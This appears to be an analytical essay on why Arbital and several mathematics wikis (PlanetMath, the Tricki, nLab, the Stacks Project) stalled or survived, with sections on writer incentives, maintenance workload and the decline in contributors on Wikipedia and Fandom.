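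This is one person's recollection after about two years, but Yuan was the kind of writer Arbital needed, and the objection to relying on other people's pages concerns a central part of the design. Andreev had presented reuse as a way to save authors work, while Yuan saw it as a loss of control. A programmer can often use another person's code without reading it if its inputs and outputs are clear, but a writer who depends on another page has to know which symbols and examples it uses and what it leaves out, and has to check again whenever somebody edits it.

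Yuan admits to feeling mild social pressure to be enthusiastic in 2016. Others probably felt it too, which would help explain why the team heard so much praise for the idea but got so few pages.

Another commenter, who had helped to build the Czech Wikipedia, thought the team had neglected what motivates volunteers day to day. On Wikipedia, people see others improve their work, get feedback, and gradually earn responsibility and even power. Andreev largely agreed, though he replied that Bruylant had worked on this part-time. Arbital had ranks for trusted users, reviewers and "arbiters", but arbiters had little to do because the site had about a dozen regulars.

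### Restricted access

Some of Arbital's critics thought the shortage of writers proved very little, because the site had kept people out. When Yudkowsky announced the Bayes guide, only invited people could comment or edit because, he said, the site did not yet have the features to manage a crowd.

By the summer of 2016, any logged-in user could create a page. But *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016) told writers that a page would stay out of public view until a reviewer from the site's mathematics community had accepted it, probably after some feedback. Arbital therefore reviewed pages before publication, although the reviewers did not have to be experts and the review had one stage instead of Nupedia's seven.

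People who wanted to help often could not tell whether they were welcome. In the comments on the 2017 status post, one person described asking how to contribute and being told about a waitlist. Another had failed to create an account and assumed the site was still closed. A third had sent friends to Arbital but felt guilty about burdening its servers, which could take 30 seconds to load a long list of pages. Visitors' comments needed approval, so when "Eric" (either Bruylant or Rogstad) shared an Arbital page on Facebook, one reader found it easier to reply there. A former Citizendium contributor, who had already seen one such project fail, thought openness was the key difference between Arbital and Wikipedia.

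Andreev accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the team had considered opening the site to the public several times, had usually held back because it was not ready, and probably should have gone ahead once. But he pointed out that they had approached forums and many individuals about mathematics, and that Yudkowsky had promoted the site on Facebook. The people they invited had been among the most enthusiastic, and he expected strangers to write even less.

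Open access would almost certainly have brought in more small corrections, judging by the wikis that lost a third of their good edits when they began to require accounts. It is less clear that open access would have produced more paths, since Yuan had a personal invitation and did not write one.

### The turn to debate

By late 2016 the team had decided that it could not expand a community around mathematics. It skipped to the second stage of the plan and rebuilt the home page around debate, with blog posts and "claims", which were statements readers could vote on. The announcement, *Arbital as single conversational locus*, presented the mathematics work as preparation for this larger goal and said there was enough money for at least another year. In 2017 Andreev wrote that the mathematics version had not been hopeless and that the team had dropped it with many ideas untried.

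The new version was also hard to join. In a page about the change, Arbital said the site would grow "slowly and carefully via invites", because the team feared that a rush of newcomers would lower the standard of discussion. Andreev again found that people wanted the result but would not do the work. Most of the bloggers he approached gave him only mild support.

Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he came back he wanted to build a blogging site for mathematicians, reasoning that people will use a better tool for something they already do. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with debate, and left. Andreev emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and got many enthusiastic replies, but by the summer he could hardly bring himself to open his laptop. He never finished the new site, and early in 2018 he was closing the company and handing the software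 to MIRI.

### Finish the tool or find the users

Andreev and Yudkowsky had disagreed from the first year about when to look for users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from people's reactions. Yudkowsky thought people could not give useful feedback on a product they had not seen working. He believed he could judge for himself whether they were building it correctly, and could bring in users once it was ready.

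His position had some basis. A path system is of little use without pages, and writers have little reason to use it without some reward, so a version with only one of these parts might fail even if the complete site would succeed. Andreev came to think that much of Arbital's value came from combining its parts. He also learned little from showing people an early version in April 2015, because he had to spend most of the time explaining what was missing.

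The outcome did not test Yudkowsky's claim. In the comments on the postmortem, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky wrote that the design had included incentives for writers from the start, that the team ran out of time before building them, and that he had never expected any of the released versions to attract many users. Andreev agrees that the product was never ready enough for a test, and concedes that finishing it might have been better. The team followed Yudkowsky's design directly for only about a year and a half.

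Yudkowsky's defence doesn't resolve the problem that Arbital needed writers long before it would have had much to offer them. Explanations were the first stage of the plan, while the ratings and karma that might have rewarded writers were the fourth and fifth. One commenter found it curious that the team had put off the incentives for years, given how much depended on them.

Nobody is likely to run the missing test now. Andreev thinks the exact design exists only in Yudkowsky's head. Another former team member wrote that neither the documents nor several long conversations had let anyone predict which ideas Yudkowsky would reject.

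Andreev's approach did not get a proper test either. He wishes he had started recruiting as soon as the first version worked, for instance by moving an existing forum for alignment researchers onto Arbital or by persuading bloggers to bring their readers. He adopted this strategy only in 2017, when he was too exhausted to carry it out. Mathematics bloggers sent encouraging replies, but the early reactions to Arbital had been encouraging too, so the replies are weak evidence that the strategy would have worked.

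The team could have learned some of what it needed to know with less work. Andreev suggests they could have drawn every screen in detail, printed the drawings, and shown them to possible users, which would have taken a month or two. A commenter with startup experience proposed asking people to write explanations before building anything, and making a plain web version of one guide to see whether readers liked the format. Asking people to write first would probably have revealed the shortage of writers in 2015. Neither of the commenter's tests would have contradicted Yudkowsky's view that the full product needed all its parts.

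### Which problems came from explanation

Many of Arbital's problems could have occurred at any startup. Yudkowsky was officially only an adviser, but the rest of the team relied on him for decisions, often followed his judgement over their own, and had to wait for him because he did not work in their office. When they took control in 2016, three people shared every decision and the work slowed again. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or much liked doing it. Andreev also admits that the path from their product to revenue was too indirect.

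They had also built too much. Arbital's index of help pages lists about 20 tags for marking that a page needed some kind of edit, such as "Needs clickbait" or "Needs splitting by mastery". Andreev used to joke that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. He had taken some comfort from the startup investor Paul Graham's advice that it can be acceptable to build a product for a single user at first. But this works only if that user is fairly typical and uses the product heavily. Few people, except perhaps college textbook writers, write explanations as long and complex as Yudkowsky's, and he did not use many of the features he asked for.

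The shortage of writers seems to be more a problem with explanatory writing in general than with Arbital's management. Distill also struggled to find authors, even with a million readers. Arbital asked for less time per page than Distill, but it required each page to fit with pages by other people and offered even less credit. Better management would have helped the team discover the shortage sooner and perhaps spend its money on pages instead of features, but it would not have made a ten-hour explanation quicker to write.

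The company's ambitions made the shortage of writers worse. Its one prolific author, Yudkowsky, wanted to write about alignment, but a site about alignment alone could not have become the next Wikipedia, so the team moved its main effort to another subject, which required recruiting other writers. A small nonprofit with no investors might have been content to serve Yudkowsky and a few colleagues, who would have known who their readers were.

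### What lasted

The Bayes guide was Arbital's clearest success. One reader commented on the postmortem that the guide had taught them and their daughter Bayes' rule, which they had given up on understanding. Andreev could not tell whether the guide succeeded because of its format or because people liked Yudkowsky's writing. The team adjusted the guide over several months to keep more readers from leaving, but retention doesn't show whether readers understood the material.

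Arbital had enough readers to test whether paths helped them, and the test would have required no additional writers. The software could have given half of the guide's readers a path suited to their answers and the other half a fixed sequence, with a problem to solve at the end. If 100 people a day had opened the guide, each group would have had 700 people after two weeks. Even if only half of them had tried the problem, that would probably have been enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share who solved it.

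Yudkowsky also wrote roughly a quarter of a million words on the site, mostly about alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. He used Arbital's special features heavily and kept writing there after the others had turned to debate. One commenter on the postmortem thought these pages did more for a newcomer's understanding of AI safety than almost any other resource, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The pages have outlasted the company. The LessWrong team moved them to its own site in 2025 and kept their paths working, but did not offer paths to authors of new pages.

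Andreev wrote in 2018 that if he ever returned to this kind of work, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety. He added that the bottleneck was good content and people who would read it, and probably not software.

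## Why some mathematics wikis stalled and others lasted

When Arbital's team turned to mathematics in 2016, other people had been running mathematics wikis for 15 years. PlanetMath, an encyclopedia, and the Tricki, a collection of problem-solving techniques, had stalled, while nLab and the Stacks Project were still growing. What the writers got out of the work better explains this difference, although there are exceptions. The difficulty of the subject and a shortage of qualified people can't explain it, because all four wikis had expert writers and readers with mathematical training.

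### PlanetMath's owned entries

PlanetMath began because of a lawsuit. In 1995 Eric Weisstein put online a large mathematics encyclopedia, later called MathWorld, and he subsequently agreed to let CRC Press publish it as a book. In March 2000 CRC sued Weisstein and his employer, Wolfram Research, for copyright violation, and the site went offline. That autumn two Virginia Tech undergraduates, Nathan Egge and Aaron Krowne, decided to build an encyclopedia with an open licence to protect it from such disputes. Joseph Corneli, a long-standing contributor, tells the story in *Proceedings of the ITP 2011 Workshop on Mathematical Wikis (MathWikis 2011)*, edited by Lange and Urban (2011). The basic software was ready by summer 2001, a few months before MathWorld came back.

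On PlanetMath, whoever wrote an entry owned it by default. The site's FAQ calls the owner a "gatekeeper". Owners could let people they chose edit the entry, or open it to anybody. Other members who found a mistake filed a correction, and the owner had to respond. If the owner did not respond in time, the software "orphaned" the entry and another member could adopt it. Scholarpedia also put one named person in charge of each page, but PlanetMath had a routine way of replacing owners who stopped answering.

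This system worked well while the site was busy. By the summer of 2011, members had filed more than 14,080 corrections, and only 48 were unanswered. About 2,561 of the corrections reported real errors, roughly two for every seven entries, and the rest concerned minor matters or suggested additions. On Citizendium, by contrast, known errors could remain for months because only certain people could change an approved page.

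PlanetMath's software also saved authors some work by automatically linking terms in an entry to the entries that defined them. These links only showed readers where to find a definition, whereas Arbital later tried to work out which pages a reader needed first.

PlanetMath's members had firm ideas about what an entry should be, as Corneli found out around 2003. He was then a graduate student with a collection of notes giving definitions and proofs for his department's exams, and he and Krowne uploaded nearly 600 of them in one night. A typical note stated a fact about the size of sets in three lines of symbols. Members complained that nobody could understand the notes without reading separate instructions, and that the site's administrator had bypassed the usual careful review. After a poll, PlanetMath orphaned all the notes, gave members a week to adopt any they wanted, and deleted most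 of them. Corneli calls the upload "a first-rate disaster", but also sees it as evidence of how strong the community's norms were.

### How PlanetMath went quiet

In 2011 PlanetMath had 8,945 entries by 298 people. Twenty-four of them had written more than 100 entries each, an average of about 275 each and 74 percent of the total. About 71 percent of these 24 had joined before 2004. That may mean the site had stopped attracting committed writers, but newer members had also had less time to reach 100 entries, and someone who joined in 2008 and wrote 25 a year would still have fallen short.

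The typical PlanetMath entry covered an advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate topic, and Wikipedia was covering many of the same topics. Wikipedia's *WikiProject Mathematics/PlanetMath Exchange* was a volunteer effort to copy PlanetMath articles that Wikipedia lacked and merge useful material from others. Corneli thought the two sites supported each other, since hundreds of Wikipedia articles reused PlanetMath's text and more than 1,500 cited it. The exchange probably helped Wikipedia more, because many more people would read and correct Wikipedia's copy of an entry, and readers then had less reason to visit the original.

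PlanetMath still had the advantage of treating proofs in more depth, but its coverage was very uneven. Its entry about itself (2013), adapted from a 2007 Wikipedia article, lists fluid mechanics, the mechanics of solids, and astronomy as subjects with only one or two topic entries each. Nobody at PlanetMath had the job of filling such gaps.

The software was another weakness. Krowne had written it for the site, and Corneli reports that it needed little upkeep once it was stable. But the developers could not keep up with members' requests for new features, and the code did not appeal to outside programmers who might have helped. A full rebuild began in 2010, first on forum software and finally on Drupal, a general program for managing websites. WikiIndex, a directory of wikis, dates the new version to March 2013.

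Significant editing seems to have stopped by the end of that year, according to nLab's *Planet Math*. Corneli had written less than two years earlier that the site was still growing, so the software change is an obvious possible cause. Members had to learn a new system, and some may not have bothered. But without monthly edit counts, we can't tell whether activity fell before or after the change. Krowne's original special-purpose software had kept the site running for 12 years, so using such software was not enough by itself to make the site fail.

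The Encyclopedia of Mathematics suggests that ordinary wiki software would not have saved PlanetMath. It uses the same software as Wikipedia, but its *Statistics* page lists 16,234 content pages and 3,607 registered users, of whom nine had been active in the previous 30 days. Its pages average 2.7 edits each since the site was set up. The site began with finished articles on standard mathematics from a printed encyclopedia, and specialists who already know the material have little reason to work on them.

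PlanetMath's long quiet period also caused trouble on Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where contributors had often linked to PlanetMath entries. Those links later stopped working. In January 2022, according to *Timeline for Old Links to PlanetMath have Broken*, one user made a spreadsheet of a couple of dozen links that needed research in web archives. The user planned to repair no more than three a day, because each repair pushed an old question back to the top of the site.

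### The Tricki's famous founders

Timothy Gowers had a much larger audience than PlanetMath's founders when he helped to start the Tricki in 2009. He had won a Fields Medal and wrote one of the most widely read mathematics blogs. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010) describes how Gowers wondered on his blog about a wiki for useful mathematical tricks, and a reader offered technical help to build it. An early post by Noo, *tricki a wiki for problem solving techniques*, also names Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, as a founder.

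The Tricki's articles described methods for solving problems. According to the mission statement quoted in *Tricki*, a blog post about the launch, the methods ranged from general advice, such as trying an easier problem first, to specific techniques. One was using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a combination of waves, to turn a linear differential equation into a polynomial one.

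For example, suppose somebody knows a function g and wants to find a function f that satisfies f − f″ = g, where f″ is the second derivative of f. The Fourier transform turns f and g into new functions F and G of a frequency ω, and turns f″ into −ω²F. The equation becomes

(1 + ω²)F = G

so F = G / (1 + ω²), and reversing the transform gives f. An encyclopedia article on the Fourier transform would start with its definition and properties. A Tricki article would start with the differential equation and explain why anybody would think of using a transform.

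This kind of knowledge is valuable to students because textbooks often leave it out, but it is hard to look up. A person stuck on a problem usually does not know which technique would help, so they can't search for it by name. The Tricki offered several ways to browse, but readers still had to recognize the right article.

The Tricki gained hundreds of articles and then stalled. It has been a read-only copy since August 2020. Its front page still recommends the site's "excellent articles", then refers readers to a blog post by Gowers about how the project developed and to MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians that also opened in 2009.

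Fame evidently brought readers and a first group of writers to the Tricki, but it could not give the writers a reason to continue. Somebody who has used a technique for 20 years gains little from writing it down. The articles also had an unfamiliar form, and Hill's comparison of early encyclopedias suggests that this is a handicap. Most mathematicians have read hundreds of proofs and definitions, but few have read an article about when to use a trick.

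### nLab as a shared notebook

nLab's founders had a more selfish purpose. The site grew out of the n-Category Café, a group blog about category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. Good ideas kept getting lost in the blog's comments, so in November 2008 its community started a wiki to develop and index them. nLab's description of itself compares it to a lab book shared by several researchers, and calls its reasons for existing "ultimately selfish". It denies being a community project for the education of humanity. The contributors made their notes public because passing readers might add something that helped with the research.

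nLab's contributors discuss changes on a separate site, the nForum, where the software now posts a short note about each edit. The wiki's pages can therefore stay fairly free of argument, though the rules also allow discussion within them.

Unfinished pages are acceptable on nLab, which was intended for rough notes. Many entries are stubs, according to the site's self-description, which invites annoyed readers to improve them. PlanetMath's members, by contrast, deleted Corneli's terse notes because the notes might give visitors the wrong idea of the encyclopedia.

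Williamson (2021) published counts of its edits, some of which are below. The last column is the number of names with at least five edits in the year, counting everybody who signed as "Anonymous" as one person.

| Year | Edits | Pages edited | Edits per edited page | Names with 5 or more edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19,875 | 2,689 | 7.4 | 56 |
| 2011 | 9,597 | 3,253 | 3.0 | 39 |
| 2013 | 11,412 | 4,201 | 2.7 | 40 |
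| 2015 | 7,723 | 3,260 | 2.4 | 44 |
| 2017 | 10,419 | 3,563 | 2.9 | 48 |
| 2019 | 9,845 | 3,704 | 2.7 | 58 |
| 2020 | 10,441 | 4,055 | 2.6 | 67 |

Activity fell after the first two years and then stayed roughly level for a decade. Pages edited in 2020 received about as many edits that year, on average, as an Encyclopedia of Mathematics page has received in its whole history. That year also had the most regular contributor names so far.

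### How much of nLab is one person

Urs Schreiber, a mathematical physicist who helped found the site, made 6,978 of its 10,441 edits in 2020, or 67 percent, and 66 percent the year before. The next named contributor, David Corfield, made 429 in 2020. Corfield pointed out that many of his own edits were proofreading while Schreiber's were substantial, so Schreiber's share of the writing may be higher than his share of the edits.

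Urs Schreiber still contributes heavily to nLab. Its log credited him with contributions to 16,529 pages in July 2025 and 17,093 by October 2026. Between those dates, he contributed to an average of more than one page a day that he had never worked on before, besides his edits to other pages. Todd Trimble, another regular contributor, joked in a 2012 reply that readers would keep emailing Schreiber because "for many people, you are the nLab".

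Schreiber explains that he does not treat contributing to the nLab as extra work. In his talk notes, *What is... the nLab* (2022), he writes that he makes essentially all his research notes there. When he finds a useful paper, he records it with a comment, and starts a stub if the topic has no page. He also notes lemmas that were hard to find and links topics he finds are related. Once he understands a new subject, he adds a section on its main idea. By the time he finishes a research article, the nLab has pages on nearly all the article's concepts, and he describes the encyclopedia as "a side effect".

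The edit counts support Schreiber's account. Apart from a page for practice edits, the most edited pages of 2019 and 2020 were mostly on topics in theoretical physics and geometry that he was publishing on at the time. He often hears colleagues say they would write for nLab if they did not have more important research writing to do. He told Williamson that they had this backwards and should use nLab for "making notes for their research, not instead of it". Another contributor replied that they worked in a similar way, adding references they could not find on nLab once they had found them elsewhere.

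But most of his colleagues have not followed his example. Stacey (2013) asked nLab's regulars to help write an article explaining the site, and they ended up discussing why so few people contributed. Schreiber put the number of active contributors in the low single digits. Corfield described the site as "predominantly driven by the research of one person". Zoran Škoda thought this was far too simple. He said that Toby Bartels had pushed the site towards the foundations of mathematics at the start, that he himself had been almost alone in writing about some kinds of geometry, and that Schreiber had taken up both subjects later. On this account, one contributor's notes became useful to another years later.

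The participants gave several reasons for not writing more. Tim Porter pointed out that universities promote people for published papers. He also found it daunting to fill the gaps in a neglected subject, because a researcher might have to write a lot of background before reaching anything new. Schreiber knew of a colleague who gave up on the nForum because of its login process. In 2021 Dmitri Pavlov complained to Williamson that pages took a long time to save and that error messages did not show where the error was.

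These complaints about nLab's software make it harder to blame PlanetMath's failure on its technology. nLab also runs on special-purpose software, and Pavlov thought it needed such extensive changes that the site might as well replace the part that displays formulas. Somebody who needs the notes will put up with a slow editor that might deter a volunteer with ten spare minutes.

Contributors other than Schreiber made 3,463 edits to nLab in 2020, or about nine a day. This suggests that nLab would still be a busy wiki by most standards if he stopped. But many of these edits may depend on him, because he writes new pages that others correct and answers people who propose changes. Hill and Shaw found something similar on Wikia, where regular members did less once there were fewer edits by strangers to respond to.

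### Anonymous edits and the end of the committee

nLab lets people edit without an account. In June 2022 Urs Schreiber (2022) warned of an unprecedented number of unexplained edits signed "Anonymous". Some were potentially useful, but whoever made them did not answer comments on the nForum, and Schreiber struggled to clean up after them. The administrators eventually blocked that exact signature, which was enough to stop the flood.

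A more serious dispute came to a head in 2025. An editor who signed as "Anonymouse" had worked on 1,080 pages, according to nLab's log, and had been adding definitions with no apparent basis in the literature. Contributors responded by requiring a citation for every addition. This proved too strict for category theory, where specialists know and use many unpublished results, called "folklore".

On 19 May Schreiber changed the home page again, asking contributors to justify edits, such as new definitions, by citing the literature, giving a proof, or providing some other check (quoted in Birchfield, 2025, *nLab policy changes*). John Baez, one of the founders of the blog behind nLab, called this "a huge change". He liked it but expected it would take a long time for every fact on the site to have a proof or a link to one.

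Group pressure seems to have influenced the editor more than the rule did. The editor gave in after several regular contributors objected together, and the log shows edits almost every day until 17 May and only one after that, in November. The rule also confused at least one person, who deleted a sentence about original research from the writing guide in June, believing that nLab had banned such research. Schreiber and Trimble explained that it had not, and the sentence went back in with a note about proofs and checks.

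nLab once had a body for settling disputes like this one. Its founding principle was that nobody should be in charge, but in October 2009 some regulars formed a steering committee for decisions that could not be avoided. nLab's *meta steering committee* page records that it dissolved itself in June 2026, because the way the site operated had changed and its services were "no longer required". The notice adds that the site now handles matters of last resort differently, without explaining how.

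nLab's committee may have had little to do, and a small community can waste a lot of time governing itself, as Citizendium did. But nLab now has no formal body to decide what happens if its main contributor leaves or falls out with the others, and Schreiber owns the web address.

### The Stacks Project's single maintainer

The Stacks Project has one person in charge. It is an open textbook on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. It aims to define algebraic stacks, a very general kind of geometric object, and to prove everything needed along the way. Anyone may send in text or corrections, and Aise Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, reviews them and decides what to accept. By October 2024 the book had 116 chapters and more than 7,500 pages.

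A book that keeps changing is hard to cite. If a paper cites Lemma 10.5 and somebody later adds a new lemma before it, the cited lemma becomes 10.6 and the old number refers to a different result. The Stacks Project therefore gives each result a permanent four-character tag, which still leads to the same statement when the result's number changes.

Researchers often need a standard fact whose proof is scattered over several older works, and the tags let them cite the result instead of repeating the proof. If a step is missing or wrong, they have a reason to report it because their own paper depends on it. They can comment on that result's page without learning how the book's other 7,500 pages fit together.

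De Jong checks that each new piece uses the same definitions as the rest and does not rely on something proved later, so nobody else has to. Nobody did this for Arbital's paths, whereas the Stacks Project has a single order and an editor who knows it. Its readers also vary much less, since contributors can assume considerable mathematical training.

Michael Doob of the University of Manitoba reached a similar view while building a wiki for a first-year linear algebra course. In a paper in Lange and Urban's proceedings, he writes that volunteers will fairly readily contribute a short section or a few exercises, but that the project needs an editor, or "dictator", to keep it consistent. His early pages were expanded lecture notes that he needed for teaching anyway. Students read them before class and found errors. More than 90 percent of those who answered a questionnaire strongly supported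 having the wiki.

A project with one maintainer can receive more contributions than that person can handle. Neil Sloane's collection of number sequences, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, started on the web in 1996 with 10,000 sequences and had 135,000 by 2008. By then Sloane was processing 200 emails a day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. Turning the collection into a wiki that others could help run took two years, and a colleague had to rewrite all the software. De Jong's project may have avoided this problem so far because few people can write about algebraic stacks, and a proof takes much longer to submit than a sequence.

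The American Mathematical Society gave de Jong a prize for exposition in 2022. The prize came about 17 years after the project began, so it cannot have been much of an incentive at the start.

### What question sites offer

Many mathematicians who do not write for wikis answer questions online. MathOverflow is for research-level questions, and Math Stack Exchange, which opened in 2010, accepts questions at any level. On both sites, readers vote on the answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. Points and badges show how much each person has contributed.

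This exchange removes most of the difficulties that kept Qiaochu Yuan from writing for Arbital. Someone might write a good answer in 20 minutes and be thanked the same day, and they do not have to maintain it. By 2011 MathOverflow ranked close to PlanetMath in estimated web traffic, although it was less than two years old and PlanetMath was ten.

Schreiber complained that MathOverflow's points and badges merely flattered people's egos. Trimble, who had written just over 300 MathOverflow answers and worked on more than 400 nLab pages, thought the contact with other people probably mattered more. People on MathOverflow had a better sense of whom they were talking to, whereas Trimble was not sure who read nLab. Trimble also seldom revised a MathOverflow answer but saw an nLab page as something to return to and expand.

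A question site does not produce an ordered account of a subject. A student who tries to learn about the Fourier transform from the 50 most popular questions on it will find several answers that explain the same definition, each in the notation of the person who asked. Other answers will assume facts that no answer proves, because the asker already knew them. Nobody has decided which question should come first. Voting can select the best answer to each question, but it doesn't measure how well the 50 answers together teach the subject.

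The sites also depend on stable references elsewhere, as the broken PlanetMath links show. MathOverflow has advised new users to check nLab before asking a question. Schreiber argued to Stacey that experts waste effort by answering the same question repeatedly and leaving useful remarks in small comment boxes. He wanted them to spend another minute putting the material in a permanent place. His figures for active contributors suggest that very few were willing to, perhaps because the asker was already satisfied.

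### Writing for one's own use

nLab and the Stacks Project suggest that a mathematics wiki lasts when writing a page helps its author's own research. Trimble said something similar in Stacey's discussion. People would contribute in proportion to what they got out of it, such as saving time or understanding something better by writing it down. Škoda objected that at least 30 percent of his activity on nLab was purely for other people's benefit. Both could be right, since somebody who visits the site every day for selfish reasons has more chances to be generous.

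The incentive works by reducing the extra time needed to make a public page. Suppose a researcher needs 40 minutes to write a private note about a lemma, and another 10 to tidy it and add links for a wiki. The researcher would have written the note anyway, so publishing it adds only 10 minutes of work. A volunteer who has no use for the note would have to spend the full 50 minutes for the wiki's sake.

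ProofWiki has lasted even though writing for it does little for anyone's research. Since 2008 its volunteers have collected proofs, mostly of standard results that are already in textbooks, and the site kept growing long after PlanetMath went quiet. Its format probably helps make up for the lack of a research benefit. Each page has one statement and its proof, with links to the definitions and earlier results that the proof uses. The task is small, and contributors already know what a proof looks like and can tell when they have finished. Some may also enjoy the work or learn from it.

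Some wikis failed even though they should have been useful to researchers. In June 2020, some members of an online category theory community were planning a wiki for applied category theory. In *Naming conventions* (Hedges, 2020), they discussed whether to copy nLab's rules for page titles, and one member noted that they did not yet have enough people to set binding guidelines. They planned to revisit the rules once they had some content and more contributors. The community has since marked the wiki's discussion area as deprecated. The wiki's intended writers had much the same use for notes as nLab's writers, but they could already write on nLab.

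Another problem with the hypothesis is that nearly every researcher takes notes, but hardly any put them on a wiki. A private file is quicker, and nobody else will change it or ask for a proof. In 2013 Schreiber regretted that a colleague was posting comments on new results about prime numbers to Google+, a social network, when the same effort could have produced a good nLab page. Useful notes therefore make a lasting wiki possible, but somebody also has to prefer working in public.

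One devoted author may be enough to keep a mathematics wiki going. nLab has depended mostly on Schreiber and continued, while PlanetMath stalled with 24 main authors. De Jong has played a similar part at the Stacks Project, as Sloane did at the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences until 2010. But these are only a few survivors, and many other wikis with one devoted author must have ended when that author lost interest. Of the three that lasted, only Sloane's has shown that it can continue without its founder's daily attention.

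Pages that people write for themselves can also be hard for others to learn from. Corneli's exam notes were useful to Corneli, but PlanetMath's members could not follow them. nLab's pages are much more readable, but even Trimble found it hard to absorb ideas by jumping between many linked pages written by different people in different moods. He wanted pages to repeat a little material so that each could stand alone, but that repetition doesn't help a researcher who already knows the background.

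A good explanation for a beginner takes still longer to write, perhaps ten hours by Andreev's estimate. The 40-minute note would save the researcher 40 minutes of that work, but they would have to spend the other nine hours and 20 minutes on somebody else's education.

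## Keeping finished pages up to date

Andreev's ten hours cover writing an explanation once. Afterwards somebody has to correct its mistakes, revise it when the subject changes, and keep the site running. This upkeep is less rewarding than writing, because an author can show a new page to colleagues, while hardly anyone notices that an old page is still right. The work also grows with every page added and continues for as long as the site exists.

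### The hours upkeep takes

If a site has N pages, and each needs a revision of h hours every T years, its upkeep takes N × h / T hours a year. A site with 1,000 pages that each need four hours of revision every two years takes 2,000 hours a year to maintain, which is about one person's full-time work. If the field changes fast enough that pages need revising every six months, the same site needs four full-time people.

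| Pages (four hours per revision) | Revised every 5 years | Every 2 years | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 hours a year | 200 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Four hours per revision is probably too low for a site organized by prerequisites, because a change to one page can affect the pages that depend on it. If an editor also spends half an hour checking each of four dependent pages, a revision takes six hours, and 1,000 pages need 3,000 hours a year.

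Upkeep also limits how large a site can get. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours a year, spends ten hours on each new page, and revises every page on the two-year schedule. Each existing page then uses up two hours a year, so the number of pages after t years is

N(t) = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

The team adds about 180 pages in its first year but only 67 in its sixth. Nobody has left or slowed down, but revising existing pages takes up more of their time. The team can never keep more than 1,000 pages up to date, or more than 250 if the field changes every six months. A team that skips the revisions can keep adding pages, but then readers can't tell which ones are out of date.

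The software needs upkeep too. PlanetMath went quiet in the year it changed its software, and LessWrong's team had to rescue Arbital's pages from a decaying site.

### Why contributor numbers fall

On large wikis, the number of people available for this work usually falls after a few years. Hill and Shaw tracked active editors (people with at least five edits in a month) over the first five years of 740 of the largest Fandom wikis. They compared each month with that wiki's own average so that a few huge wikis wouldn't dominate the result. On average, the number of active editors rose and then declined. The eight largest language editions of Wikipedia show a similar pattern. English Wikipedia's contributor numbers peaked in March 2007, about six years after it started, while its readership kept growing.

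Hill and Shaw reject the explanation that the volunteers had finished the job, because Spanish and Hindi Wikipedia also declined, despite having far fewer articles than the English edition and a smaller share of their speakers editing. The editions also peaked in different years, so a single outside event, such as the rise of Facebook, can't easily explain the pattern. In the University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, Hill adds that attempts to contribute keep increasing while the amount of new content falls.

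This evidence counts against the idea that wikis decline because they have covered their subjects. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people leave once they have written what they wanted to write, which could happen after a few years on a wiki of any size. The continuing attempts to contribute are also hard to interpret, because some are vandalism.

Hill and Shaw think the main cause is that communities raise barriers as they grow. Damaging edits made up about 5 percent of edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2004 and around 30 percent in 2007, when there were between 20,000 and 40,000 a day. Wikipedia's popularity had given people more reason to interfere. The clothing company The North Face, for example, worked with an advertising firm to replace Wikipedia's photographs of parks with pictures showing its products. Regular members responded to such threats with stricter rules,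 and they also turned away more well-meaning newcomers.

*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) summarizes the original 2013 study of English Wikipedia by Halfaker and colleagues, which found that the decline coincided with more rejection of good-faith newcomers, who then left. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) reports the same link on the Wikia wikis. These are correlations, and newcomers to an older wiki may simply make worse edits. The wikis that suddenly required accounts are better evidence that a barrier alone can cause a decline.

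A third explanation is that early members keep too much power. The sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", according to which a few early leaders come to monopolize power as an organization grows, and their interests drift away from those of other members. Shaw and Hill tested this on 683 of the largest Wikia wikis. They found that:

- The odds of appointing a new administrator fell as a wiki grew, by a factor of 0.81 for each log unit of registered contributors. If these are natural logarithms, growing from 70 contributors to 700 cuts the odds by about 38 percent.
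- Administrators did more of the administrative work on larger wikis.
- Administrators undid more of the edits made by experienced contributors. The estimate is 5 percent more for every 1 percent increase in accounts, which can hold only for small changes, since doubling a wiki's size would otherwise multiply these reversals by 32.

The last result matters most for upkeep, because experienced contributors are the most likely to look after old pages. But Shaw and Hill measured who held authority and how they used it, not whether anybody left as a result. They also found that some of the wikis were more democratic than others. nLab and the Stacks Project have each lasted with one dominant person, so concentrated power does not always drive away the people a site needs. The evidence for barriers is stronger, although leaders who stop appointing others may be one reason they persist.

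### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) has kept its entries up to date for three decades by making revision part of each author's job. The philosopher Edward Zalta started it in 1995 with two text files, on Turing machines and the logician Gottlob Frege, according to a *New Yorker* profile quoted in *The SEP* (Weinberg, 2026). The most comprehensive philosophy encyclopedia then dated from 1967 and lacked major work by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and John Rawls. Zalta wanted a refereed reference work that would change as philosophy did. His colleague Uri Nodelman told Stanford News (2015) that they saw it as "a way of organizing people to produce and maintain this reference work".

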